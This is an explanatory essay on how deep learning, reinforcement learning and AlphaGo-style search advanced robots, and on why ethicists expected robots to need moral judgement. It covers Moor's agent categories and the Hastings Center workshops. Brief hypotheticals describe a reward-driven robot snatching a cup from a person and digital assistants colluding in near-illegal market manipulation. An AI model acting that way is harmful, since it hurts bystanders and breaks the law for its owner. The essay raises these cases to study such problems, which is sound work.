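# Deep learning and the expectation that robots would need moral judgement

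## What are deep learning and machine moral judgement?

Deep learning gets a computer to do something by giving it examples. Engineers train a neural network, a large mathematical function with many layers, on a large amount of data, and the network learns to pick out useful features that nobody specified. Moral judgement means deciding which action is right or permissible by weighing the morally relevant features of a situation. Philosophers dispute whether a machine's output ever counts as moral judgement.

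In the mid-2010s, deep learning, combined with some older techniques, was removing obstacles that had kept robots in controlled settings. Some researchers in philosophy, bioethics and law concluded that robots would soon act in homes, on roads and in war, where they would face choices that call for moral judgement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes robots as "physical machines that move". They take in their surroundings through sensors and act on them through actuators, such as a gripper or a wheel. Driverless cars and the welding arms in car factories are both robots. The typical industrial robot follows a complete script with hardly any sensory input and no learning, so its designers know in advance more or less everything it will do. The moral questions get harder when designers can't predict a robot's behaviour this well.

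### How a neural network learns

Suppose a carmaker wants software that can tell whether a photograph from a car's front camera shows a pedestrian. To a computer, a black-and-white photograph 100 pixels wide and 100 pixels high is a list of 10,000 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Nobody can write good rules for turning that list into "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", because people wear long coats, push prams and step out from behind vans.

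A neural network does the job with many copies of one simple component, the unit. A unit takes in some numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice of f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose a unit has just two inputs, a pixel and its right-hand neighbour, with weights of +1 and −1 and b at zero. On a plain wall both pixels might have a brightness of 0.8, so the output is 0. Where the light wall meets a dark trouser leg, the pixels might read 0.8 and 0.1, so the output is 0.7. The unit therefore works as a small edge detector. Units in the next layer take the outputs of such detectors and can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers can respond to something like a leg or a head. The last layer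 gives one number between 0 and 1, which the engineers read as the probability that the picture contains a pedestrian. "Deep" refers to the number of layers.

A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. They start out random, so the network's first answers are worthless. Engineers run the network on photographs that people have already labelled. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.2 that a picture contains a pedestrian, and the picture does contain one. A standard measure of the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, which here is about 1.6. An answer of 0.9 would have given an error of about 0.1. The program uses calculus to work out, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight went up slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in whichever direction lowers the error, and goes on to the next pictures.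 After very many such steps, the engineers test the network on photographs it has never processed.

Two consequences matter for ethics. First, the finished detector is a long list of weights, and an engineer can print them all and still be unable to explain why the network missed a particular cyclist. Second, the detector's behaviour depends on its training examples. A network trained on daytime photographs may do badly at night, and an engineer couldn't tell this from reading the code.

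Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A robot arm learning to lift cups tries a movement and receives a reward of, say, 1 if it lifts the cup and 0 if it doesn't. Over many attempts, the program shifts towards the movements that brought higher rewards. Formally, it looks for a policy, a rule that assigns actions to situations, that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned partly in this way. Only the reward counts, so if the designers didn't account in it for a person holding the cup, the robot would still receive 1 for snatching the cup out of her hand.

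Inverse reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction. The program gets records of behaviour and infers the goals or rewards that would explain it. From recordings of drivers who slow down outside schools, it might infer that they care a lot about not hitting children. But a strong dislike of speeding fines would explain the same recordings, and more data of the same kind won't show which explanation is right. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that machines will learn morals by watching people, as is the fact that people often behave badly. In *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, a draft report for the bioethics institute The Hastings Center, Wallach, Gomes and colleagues credited an "explosion of useful applications" to deep learning combined with other machine learning approaches, including these two.

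### What makes a machine's choice a moral one

Suppose the pedestrian detector gives a probability of 0.3. A simple rule would be to brake whenever the expected harm of driving on exceeds the expected harm of stopping needlessly. If the engineers treat hitting a pedestrian as 1,000 times worse than a needless emergency stop, the car should brake at any probability above 1 in 1,001, so 0.3 is far more than enough. But training on photographs will not produce the figure of 1,000, because somebody has to judge how a stranger's life compares with a jolt to the passengers and some risk of a rear-end collision.

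A choice is moral, roughly, when its options differ in what they do to people, or to others who deserve consideration, and success at the task does not settle which option is better. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) illustrate this in *Why Machine Ethics?*. A good chess computer wins games and a good robotic vacuum cleaner cleans floors, but a multipurpose robot's purpose does not determine whether a good one should rush to help a stranger when that delays its owner's errands.

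In the braking example, the engineers made the moral choice when they picked the number. In 2006 James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, published a scheme that sorts machines by the role ethics plays in the machine itself, and it became the usual starting point for the field. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) is the popular version. An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine, for example, is designed to give out the right amount and limit daily withdrawals, although nothing inside it represents honesty.

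An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. It acts "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". Moor had no real machine as an example, so he used Robby, the robot in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*, who cannot kill a human even under orders. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something), and the only familiar examples are normal adult humans.

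Laboratories have since built a few robots that may reach the explicit level. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, describe one by Selmer Bringsjord's group that guards a prisoner of war and must either hit back at an attacker or refrain. A formal logic in its software marks actions as forbidden, permitted or obligatory. Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, and they called the robots arguably explicit but with "very limited ethics".

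The categories in Moor's scheme are not sharply separated. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, conceded that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, object that he never defines a moral agent, and that one can doubt whether an autopilot, their own example of an implicit agent, is an agent at all. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents. He may well be right about the word, but the scheme still works without it, because one can still ask whether the ethics is only in the designers' minds or also in something the machine computes.

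Wendell Wallach, of Yale's bioethics centre, and the philosopher Colin Allen distinguished operational from functional morality by whether designers can foresee the situations a machine will meet. Operational morality is acceptable behaviour that designers fix in advance because they can anticipate those situations, as with driverless metro trains, which Allen and colleagues call "ethically oblivious". Functional morality is a machine's own capacity to assess moral features of situations its designers did not foresee. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach argues that any robot likely to meet such situations will need some method for evaluating its options. In an interview with Yale Scientific, a student magazine, he placed even the most advanced machines of the day at the operational level.

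Wallach and Allen also place machines on two scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. A hammer has neither. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy but almost no ethical sensitivity. Commentators disagree about whether it counts as operational, but it does on the definition above. The pedestrian detector is also operational. It can detect pedestrians its designers never saw because it has generalised about what people look like, but it has not learned how to treat them.

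### Effects, representation and responsibility

When someone says a machine made a moral decision, they may mean that its choice had moral effects, that the machine represented moral considerations, or that it is morally responsible for what it did. Writers on robots often shift between these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

The moral effects of computers' decisions are easy to establish. Allen once drove from Texas to California and found at a petrol station that his credit card no longer worked, because the card company's computer had flagged a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home as suspicious. He phoned the company, and a person removed the flag. A refusal like that could leave a driver stranded, even if the computer's calculation included nothing about that possibility.

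A machine represents moral considerations if something in its processing stands for a person's safety, consent or privacy, and its output would change if that something changed. An engineer can look for the rule in a program of written rules, but finding a representation in a neural network is much harder, because its units aren't labelled and the network could match human verdicts in every test case by detecting a feature that merely correlates with the moral one. Allen and colleagues think that complex machines need such representation to protect the people around them. A toaster that catches fire is not to blame, though its designers might be, and an autonomous system that causes harm in ignorance may be just as blameless, but people still get hurt. They argue that to minimise harm, the system has to register possible harmful consequences and select its actions accordingly.

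Moral responsibility requires much more. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite the philosopher Kenneth Himma, who holds that a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in the standard cases. He holds that this requires consciousness. They also cite Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who distinguish accountability from responsibility. An agent is morally accountable if it is the source of a morally significant act, and responsible only if it also had the right intentional states. Moor similarly holds that a robot that is not a full ethical agent can be "causally responsible" for a harm, and that the sensible response is to repair the robot.

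Moor denies that a machine must be conscious to handle moral considerations well, since a chess program plays good chess without being conscious. The comparison is weaker than it looks because morality has no equivalent of the rules that settle who has won a chess game. Moor's own answer is to ask the robot for its justifications and compare them with those of good human decision-makers. That could support a claim that the robot is competent, but it would not change who is to blame for its actions.

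Most early researchers deliberately set aside the question of responsibility. Allen and colleagues describe the engineering task as getting artificial agents "to act as if they were moral agents", and admit that they disagree among themselves about whether a computer could have a mind. The usual term for such a machine, "artificial moral agent", therefore does not imply that it has a mind or is responsible for its actions.

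### Machine ethics before 2012

Machine ethics is the field that tries to make machines take moral considerations into account when they make choices. Winfield and colleagues distinguish it from the far larger field of AI ethics, which deals with how people who build and use the machines should behave. The philosopher Peter Danielson published a book on virtuous robots for virtual games in 1992, and by 2005 the field had enough researchers for a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Allen and colleagues list some of the symposium's contributions, which include a learning model that applied moral duties to informed consent, an attempt to mechanise deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), a tool for analysing rules case by case, and one neural network for evaluating ethical decisions. Susan and Michael Anderson, who helped edit the proceedings, also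 built an adviser for a narrow class of medical dilemmas.

Most of the other work was theoretical. In 2009 Wallach called the field a series of philosophical reflections "peppered with a few experiments". *Moral machines* (Wallach and Allen, 2009), the book that did most to set out the subject, described the software then controlling autonomous systems as "ethically blind". Wallach and Allen meant the book to guide engineers, but a reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found that its approach to rule-based morality drew more on philosophy than on engineering.

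The researchers did agree on a way to sort the possible methods, which goes back to Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial morality*. A top-down approach builds moral decisions from stated principles, such as the Ten Commandments or the utilitarian rule of doing the most good for the most people. Its trouble is that principles are abstract and the world is large: a utilitarian machine would have to work out the effects of each option on everyone, with no obvious point at which to stop. In a bottom-up approach the machine learns from experience, for instance through rewards for praiseworthy behaviour, much as a child does, but designers find it hard to steer the learning towards an explicitly ethical goal. Hybrid approaches use both, and Wallach thought that nothing less would do. (Winfield and colleagues use "top-down" and "bottom-up" the other way round, which can confuse anyone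 who reads them side by side.)

Allen (2011), in *The Future of Moral Machines*, wrote that machines capable of following moral principles seemed "as remote today as the word 'robot' is old", and the word dates from a play of 1920. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy replied on the same page that principles were the wrong target. He argued that people can tell whether an act was negligent without any general criterion of negligence, and that what is appropriate in one case may be wrong in another that hardly differs from it. He suggested that connectionist machines, an older name for neural networks, might learn from past cases under guidance, as children do. Engineers might then copy the resulting competence directly into another machine, which no human teacher can do with a pupil. Allen answered that he and Wallach had discussed the affinity between Dancy's view and neural networks in their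 book, with approval. But two years earlier, Wallach had judged that the learning algorithms of the day were far from matching even the learning of very young children.

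## What did deep learning add to robots, and which other techniques did it need?

Deep learning gave robots a workable way to recognise what is in front of their cameras, but a robot that recognises a cup still needs a way to pick it up. The systems that drew attention between 2012 and 2016 combined neural networks with reinforcement learning, search through possible futures, and a good deal of hand-written code.

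### Why perception held robots back

A factory's welding arm can repeat the same movements because every car door arrives in the same place at the same angle. In a kitchen, a cup may be behind the kettle, in shadow or upside down. A robot has to find the cup before it can apply any rule about cups, and for decades no software could do this reliably. Wallach and colleagues report that Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, had begun to feel that vision and speech recognition were "essentially unsolved (and possibly unsolvable) problems".

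Before 2012, image recognition usually had two stages. Engineers designed features by hand, such as a count of the edges running in each direction within a small patch of the picture. A fairly simple learning program then sorted pictures using those features. The program could use only what the engineers had chosen to measure, so if their features didn't distinguish a cyclist from a signpost, more training pictures wouldn't help.

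The change came in a yearly contest called ImageNet, in which programs trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 classes. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep learning system in 2010 or 2011. The only one in 2012 came from the University of Toronto. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes it as a convolutional network with 60 million weights. Such a network applies the same small detectors at every position in the picture, so it has to learn only once what an edge or a wheel looks like.

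The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), gives the Toronto network's error as 16.4% and the runner-up's as 26.2%. The often-quoted figure of 15.3% is for a version trained on extra pictures. The runner-up used hand-designed features and did no better than the 2011 winner, whose error was 25.8%, so the older approach seems to have stalled. Convolutional networks were already decades old, and Wallach and colleagues credit the success of deep learning to faster computers, better hardware designs and large databases.

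By 2014 nearly every team had switched to deep learning. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts the winning error rate at 3.57% in 2015, compared with about 5% for a trained person, and at 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the task.

A robot needs to know where an object is before it can pick it up. The contest behind the 2015 result, which some people called superhuman, didn't test for this. A program could get full marks without indicating where in the picture the object was. A separate test also required the program to draw a box around the object that matched the true box reasonably well. The Toronto network had the best result on that test in 2012, with an error of 34.2%.

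### From recognising to acting

In 2013 a team at DeepMind connected a convolutional network to reinforcement learning. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same design on seven old video games, one game at a time. The network received the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and gave one number for each possible joystick action. The number, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards. Correct estimates satisfy this equation:

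Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount on later rewards, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next. Suppose the network's estimate for moving left is 2.0. The program moves left, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a screen where the best action has an estimate of 1.5. With γ at 0.9, the right-hand side comes to 2.35, so the training program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the estimate of 2.0. Nobody has to label the screens, because the correction comes from the game's score.

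Earlier attempts to combine neural networks with this kind of learning had often been unstable, partly because successive screens are nearly identical and partly because the program's current behaviour determines which screens it sees next. A program that mostly moves left, for example, will train mostly on the left side of the screen. Mnih and colleagues reduced both problems by storing the latest million frames and training on random draws from them.

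The network beat all previous methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. It averaged 168 points against the human's 31 in *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, but only 1,705 against the human's 28,010 in *Seaquest*, a submarine game. The human scores came from about two hours of play on each game, so "expert" is probably too strong a word. Mnih and colleagues explained that the games where the network did badly require strategy over long stretches of time. The group published a follow-up in *Nature* in 2015.

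Because scores differ widely between games, Mnih and colleagues trained their network with every gain counted as +1 and every loss as −1. They acknowledged that the network then couldn't distinguish large rewards from small ones. This does little harm in *Breakout*, but a delivery robot trained this way would treat a scratched bumper and a person's broken leg as equally bad.

### AlphaGo as a combination of techniques

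DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, is the clearest case of deep learning needing other methods. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 board and try to surround territory. A player has roughly 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, which makes about 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences, too many for any computer to check. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo reduces the problem by considering only promising moves and judging positions without playing every line to the end.

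The policy network proposes moves by taking in a board position and giving a probability for each legal move. Silver and colleagues first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players in about 30 million positions from an online Go server. On games outside its training data, it predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. But this training taught it to imitate experts rather than to win, and it does not check whether a natural-looking move loses a group of stones ten turns later.

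Self-play changed the training goal to winning games. Silver and colleagues copied the policy network and had the copy play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end of the game. After a day of training on 50 graphics processors, and about 1.28 million games, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network.

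Self-play also supplied data for the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. Silver and colleagues first trained it on whole human games, but it memorised them because neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and took a single position from each, which made the two errors almost equal, at about 0.23.

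Tree search ties the networks together. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of moves, choosing at each step the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result of the lines of play the program has already tried through that move. P is the probability the policy network gives the move, and N is the number of times the program has tried it. At first, the program therefore favours moves to which the policy network gives a high probability, but a move's bonus shrinks each time the program tries it, so the program soon keeps returning to the move only if its results are good.

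When the program reaches a new position, it evaluates it in two ways. It takes the value network's estimate, and it plays the game out to the end with a crude but very fast move-picker, a process Go programmers call a rollout. It averages the two results and uses the average to update Q for every move on the line. After searching many lines, it plays the move it has visited most.

Silver and colleagues then removed parts of the program and had the resulting versions play one another. The table gives their ratings on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. In versions without the policy network, they replaced it with a simpler method of picking moves based on small board patterns.

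| Parts in use | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Search with rollouts only | 1457 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1517 |
| Search with value network only | 1655 |
| Search with value network and rollouts | 2077 |
| Search with policy and value networks | 2177 |
| Search with policy network and rollouts | 2416 |
| All parts | 2890 |

The strongest rival program, Crazy Stone, was rated 1929. By these ratings, the policy network alone would usually lose to Crazy Stone and would beat the complete AlphaGo in fewer than one game in 1,000. Oddly, the search worked better with the policy network that imitated humans than with the one improved through self-play. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people consider a more varied set of good moves.

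In October 2015, a version of AlphaGo running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, by five games to nil. Fan won two of five informal games played at faster speeds. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

AlphaGo's designers still hand-coded the rules of Go, the search procedure, and some of the networks' input features, including whether a move would succeed in a standard capturing sequence called a ladder. The rules matter most for applying the method to robots. They let the program calculate exactly which position follows any move, so it can simulate thousands of continuations, but no one can write an equally exact function for what a toddler near a robot will do next.

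In an essay in the Hastings report by Wallach and colleagues, Carla Gomes and Selman compare Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of moves, with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess through self-play. AlphaZero is the stronger player, but Deep Blue's systematic search can sometimes guarantee that it won't lose within a certain number of moves. AlphaZero's network might badly misjudge an unusual position, much as doctored pictures can fool a vision network. Gomes and Selman conclude that AlphaZero is in a sense less trustworthy, although its own search makes such errors less harmful. Their point applies to robots too, because a robot that performs well on average can still fail in strange ways.

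### Training on a real arm

A robot arm that needed ten seconds for each attempt would have to run continuously for almost five months to make as many attempts as the 1.28 million games AlphaGo played against itself, and it would spend much of that time colliding with objects. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) found a way to train a network on a real robot with only tens of minutes of movement.

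In most earlier learning robots, one piece of software located the object, another chose a movement, and a hand-designed controller turned the movement into motor commands. Learning usually improved only one of these pieces, so the vision software never adapted to the task. Levine and colleagues instead used a single network that took in a camera image and joint readings and output the turning force for each of the arm's seven motors. The network had 92,000 weights, making it several hundred times smaller than the ImageNet winner.

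They trained it with some help that the finished robot would not have:

1. The experimenters put the object in one of several known positions, so the training program had its exact coordinates.
2. A simple reinforcement learning method worked out a good movement for each of those positions.
3. The network learned to produce the same motor forces from the camera image, without the coordinates.
4. The program went back and forth between the last two steps. Otherwise a small error would bring the arm into a situation that no training example covered, where it would make a larger one.

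The simple controllers from step 2 moved the real arm during training, so the experimenters never had to run a half-trained network on expensive hardware. After training, the network could handle objects in new positions. The robot learned to screw a cap onto a bottle, put a block into a shape-sorting cube, hang a coat hanger on a rack and fit the claw of a toy hammer under a nail. Training vision and movement together gave more consistent results than training them separately.

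These tasks were modest and relied heavily on people, who chose each one and wrote a formula to measure success, such as the distance between the object in the gripper and its target. Still, the experiment showed that deep learning could turn pixels into actions on a physical machine, not just in a video game.

### One moment of driving

A driverless car has to do all of this in traffic. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres an hour. A cyclist 30 metres ahead is riding at 5 metres per second, and a parked van blocks the cyclist's path 10 metres further on. A typical design splits the car's software into stages, though companies divide the work differently.

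The first stage is detection, which is mostly learned. A neural network finds the cyclist and the van in the camera images. Hand-written geometric code then combines its output with distance measurements to place both on a map of the road.

The car must next predict what the cyclist will do. Hand-written physics can extend the cyclist's present path in a straight line, but that line runs into the back of the van. A network trained on recordings of traffic can instead give a high probability that the cyclist will swing out to the left in about two seconds. If the car begins to brake now, it can settle in 10 metres behind the cyclist by slowing at about 2 metres per second squared, which is ordinary braking, but if it waits until the cyclist swings out, the gap will have shrunk to 12 metres and no normal car can brake hard enough to stay 10 metres behind.

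The planning stage usually combines techniques. A search procedure generates possible paths, such as braking gently, overtaking before the van or changing lanes, and scores each one for safety, progress and comfort. Engineers may set the weights in that score by hand, or a program may learn them from human drivers. Numbers like the 1,000 in the earlier braking example enter the software through these weights.

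A separate check then compares the chosen path with rules that engineers wrote, such as a speed limit or a minimum gap of 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist. If the path breaks a rule, the planner must generate another, and if none passes, the car defaults to an action such as braking in its lane. Finally, a hand-written controller turns the path into brake pressure and a steering angle, and the cycle starts again a fraction of a second later.

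Vallor and Bekey (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots*, describe a design that uses more learning. Their network takes in the road conditions, the light, and the car's speed, position and destination, and outputs pedal and steering commands. An input pattern that indicates a cyclist on the right shifts the output towards slowing slightly and edging left. They contrast this with a hand-written rule that switches on the indicator 75 metres before a right turn. Such rules work well for indicators, but Vallor and Bekey argue that real roads present too many ambiguous and unpredictable situations for rules alone.

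They also warn that even a well-trained network will occasionally produce an output that nobody foresaw. This is a good reason to keep a hand-written check after the learned stages, but the check depends on detection, so the 1.5-metre rule can't be applied to a cyclist the network has missed. The rule also covers only the situations that the people who wrote it thought of, which makes it operational morality in Wallach and Allen's sense.

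### What was still missing in 2016–2018

Wallach was enthusiastic about deep learning but cautious about how much it could do. In an interview with Shelton (2016), *Shaping tomorrow's smart machines*, he said that it had overcome long-standing obstacles in machine perception and learning, but that smart machines were "still quite primitive" compared with wise and creative humans. That September, in Carnegie Council's *The Pros, Cons, and Ethical Dilemmas of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he called deep learning a narrow form of learning. He also claimed that a deep learning computer could accurately label all the objects in a photograph. This claim was too strong, and the Hastings report he edited about two years later conceded that accurate and reliable computer vision had not fully arrived.

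The same report listed common sense, reasoning, planning, analogy and the meaning of language as things computers were still very poor at. These are serious gaps for a household robot. People use common sense to realise that a child may be following a ball that rolls into the road. They use analogy to work out how to hold a wok when they have only ever used a saucepan. A robot that matched words to objects without understanding the request might respond to "put the baby's bottle somewhere warm" by putting it in the oven.

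Planning belongs on the list even after AlphaGo, because AlphaGo planned within a game. Its designers had supplied all the rules, every move had a known result, and the score determined who had won. A robot asked to tidy the living room has no list of legal moves and no exact test of when the room is tidy.

As for language, IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but it answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. Vallor and Bekey pointed out in 2017 that no program had ever passed the unrestricted version of the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest in which computers tried to pass for human in written conversation.

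Some of these gaps have since narrowed, most obviously in language. Large neural networks trained on text now hold fluent conversations, and some newer robots use related networks to follow spoken or written instructions. Long-range strategy has improved too. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that a system published in 2020 succeeded at 57 Atari games, including a few that earlier systems had long failed to play well, with the help of an extra controller that managed its learning. This is weaker evidence about common sense or planning in a home, because an Atari game keeps score and lets the player start again.

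## Why did researchers in philosophy, bioethics and law expect robots that would face moral choices?

The researchers reasoned that a robot able to recognise what is around it could work outside the factory. There it would meet situations its designers had never thought of, and in some of them it would have to choose between actions that affect people differently. This argument appears in several essays in the 2018 Hastings report by Wallach and colleagues, although the essayists did not all accept every step.

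### From perception to moral choice

Selman was a credible source for the claim that machines could now perceive, because he had doubted computer vision until deep learning changed his mind. Wallach and colleagues added that deep learning had made AI relatively easy to deploy, since anyone with a large database on one subject could now search it for patterns with online tools. This ease of deployment is weak evidence about robots, because hospital staff can check a pattern in their records before they act on it, but a robot that misjudges a staircase can fall before anyone catches the error.

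Gomes and Selman thought the AI of 2018 was good enough for driverless cars, because the cars only had to be much safer than human drivers, not avoid every accident. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, who wrote the report's essay on machine ethics, expected further breakthroughs in machine learning to widen the range of places where machines could work safely. Both views were forecasts about engineering. Robots need more than perception to work outside controlled settings, and computers still lacked the common sense and planning that a robot in a kitchen needs.

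Designers can't foresee every situation a robot will face, partly because there are too many. If 20 yes-or-no facts matter to a home robot, such as whether a child is in the room and whether the cooker is on, they combine into 1,048,576 situations. No design team will think about each one. Wallach and colleagues also cite Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* for the point that complex systems sometimes fail when nobody has done anything wrong.

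Gomes and Selman were less concerned about this. They expected driverless cars and cleaning robots to work in "relatively controlled and well-understood settings", where good engineering could keep safety manageable, and they worried more about systems whose analysis people can't follow. They have a point, because designers don't have to consider a million situations one at a time. A single rule, such as stopping whenever something touches the robot's arm, covers many of them. Rules fail when two of them conflict, or when following one does harm nobody expected.

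Vallor argues that when designers can't anticipate every circumstance, the machine needs routines for making explicit moral decisions. Wallach had long held much the same view. Vallor's example is a care robot that is due to deliver medicine but has a low battery. It could deliver on time and risk running flat, or recharge and deliver late, and the right choice depends on how badly the patient needs that medicine.

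The last step of the argument, from unforeseen situations to moral decisions by the machine, is the weakest. A robot that meets something new can often stop or phone a nurse, and its owner can keep it out of places where it would meet too many surprises. Sometimes stopping or waiting is itself a moral choice, as when a car stops in front of a lorry or a robot waits for a reply while a diabetic patient goes without insulin. But the argument doesn't show how common such situations are. Vallor herself expected that for the next decade or two most artificial agents would be single-purpose machines that face a limited range of moral problems.

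The argument also needs all four steps to hold. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, should give the conclusion only about a 41% chance.

### From the 2009 panel to the Hastings workshops

The worry about robots in homes, on roads or in war came before deep learning. Well before 2012, researchers in machine ethics were asking what a robot that brings drugs to a housebound patient should do if the patient refuses them. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who later took part in the Hastings workshops, published a book on lethal behaviour in autonomous robots in 2009. Allen's 2011 essay on moral machines mentioned self-driving cars. In *If and Then* (2007), Nordmann had already mentioned a proposal to change criminal codes so that courts could hold machines responsible, attributing it to the futurologist Ian Pearson "and many others".

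Deep learning changed how seriously AI researchers took the long-term dangers of their work. In February 2009, Selman and Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel discussed machines smarter than people and considered the prospect neither urgent nor likely. Its interim report that August recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which machines would rapidly improve themselves, and about any large-scale loss of control.

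In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, brought leading AI researchers to a meeting in Puerto Rico. Selman said there that most AI researchers now had some concern about superintelligence because of breakthroughs in perception and learning. Wallach and colleagues quote him without citing a survey, and the people at a meeting on AI safety were not a random sample of the field.

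Both the scepticism of 2009 and the concern of 2015 were about superintelligence, so neither shows what AI researchers thought about a delivery robot that must decide whether to block a wheelchair user's path. The Puerto Rico programme was mainly about the safety of machines with general intelligence, though it also covered lost jobs and the United Nations talks on banning autonomous weapons.

The meeting did bring money for research on AI safety. Elon Musk promised the institute ten million dollars, and other donors later added to it. Wallach attended and noticed how few of the others came from machine ethics, engineering ethics or the study of how complex systems fail. He, Selman and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a series of workshops to bring these fields together. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, joined as a fourth chair, and The Hastings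 Center submitted the proposal.

The Future of Life Institute's *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines* lists a recommended grant of $180,000, less than 2% of Musk's promise. The project summary names driverless cars, service robots and autonomous weapons, and raises the question of whether engineers can design such machines to take "morally significant actions previously reserved for human actors". The institute also funded a Duke University group, led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, that wanted programs to learn from people's moral judgements.

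Wallach told Shelton in February 2016 that the few scholars who called for responsible innovation in AI had been "in the wilderness" until deep learning revived the concern about superintelligence. Those scholars mostly worked on more immediate dangers, but the renewed concern brought them an audience.

The first workshop almost certainly took place in April 2016, the date given in Russell's essay and in Wallach's slides, *Silo-Busting* (Wallach, 2016). Wallach and colleagues give the autumn of 2015 in their introduction to the report that contains Russell's essay, but Shelton wrote in February 2016 that Wallach had recently received the money to develop the workshops. Wallach lists the second workshop for October or November 2016 and the third for April 2018. His slides are dated 5 January 2016, presumably a slip for 2017, since they record what the first workshop left out.

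Each workshop had 20 to 25 participants, and 50 people appear on the combined list. They include the philosopher David Chalmers, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Yann LeCun of Facebook, and an official from the US Office of Naval Research. The group agreed to set aside autonomous weapons, unemployment and explicitly legal questions because other groups were already giving these more serious attention. The project therefore hardly covered autonomous weapons, one of the three settings in which people expected robots to face moral choices. Wallach remained interested in the subject, and at a scientific meeting in Washington in February 2016 he called for a presidential order declaring that lethal autonomous weapons violate international humanitarian law.

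The case study at the third workshop was a personal digital assistant, a program on a phone that learns its owner's preferences and acts on them, so it was not a robot either. Such programs could already book restaurants and buy airline tickets. The participants imagined assistants dealing with one another, first to arrange meetings and later to coordinate share purchases in ways that come close to illegal market manipulation. Russell added that an assistant would need constraints against stealing money or giving away passwords, and some way to balance its owner's wishes against those of the people it bothers on her behalf.

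The choice was sensible, since researchers could study an assistant without building a body for it. It also shows that the argument from perception left out machines without cameras, which were already making morally significant choices. An assistant that rigs a share price makes such a choice without seeing anything, much as the card company's computer did when it cut off Allen's credit. Better vision might bring machines into more situations of this kind.

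### What bioethics and law contributed

Bioethics contributed cases in which helping someone conflicts with respecting her wishes. If the housebound patient refuses her pills, a robot that insists may protect her health but override her choice. Machine ethicists had already examined whether a computer could apply the principles of biomedical ethics, which include respecting a patient's decisions, doing good and avoiding harm. These principles cover what is at stake in the refusal, but they have no set ranking, so a programmer still has to decide how insistent the robot should be.

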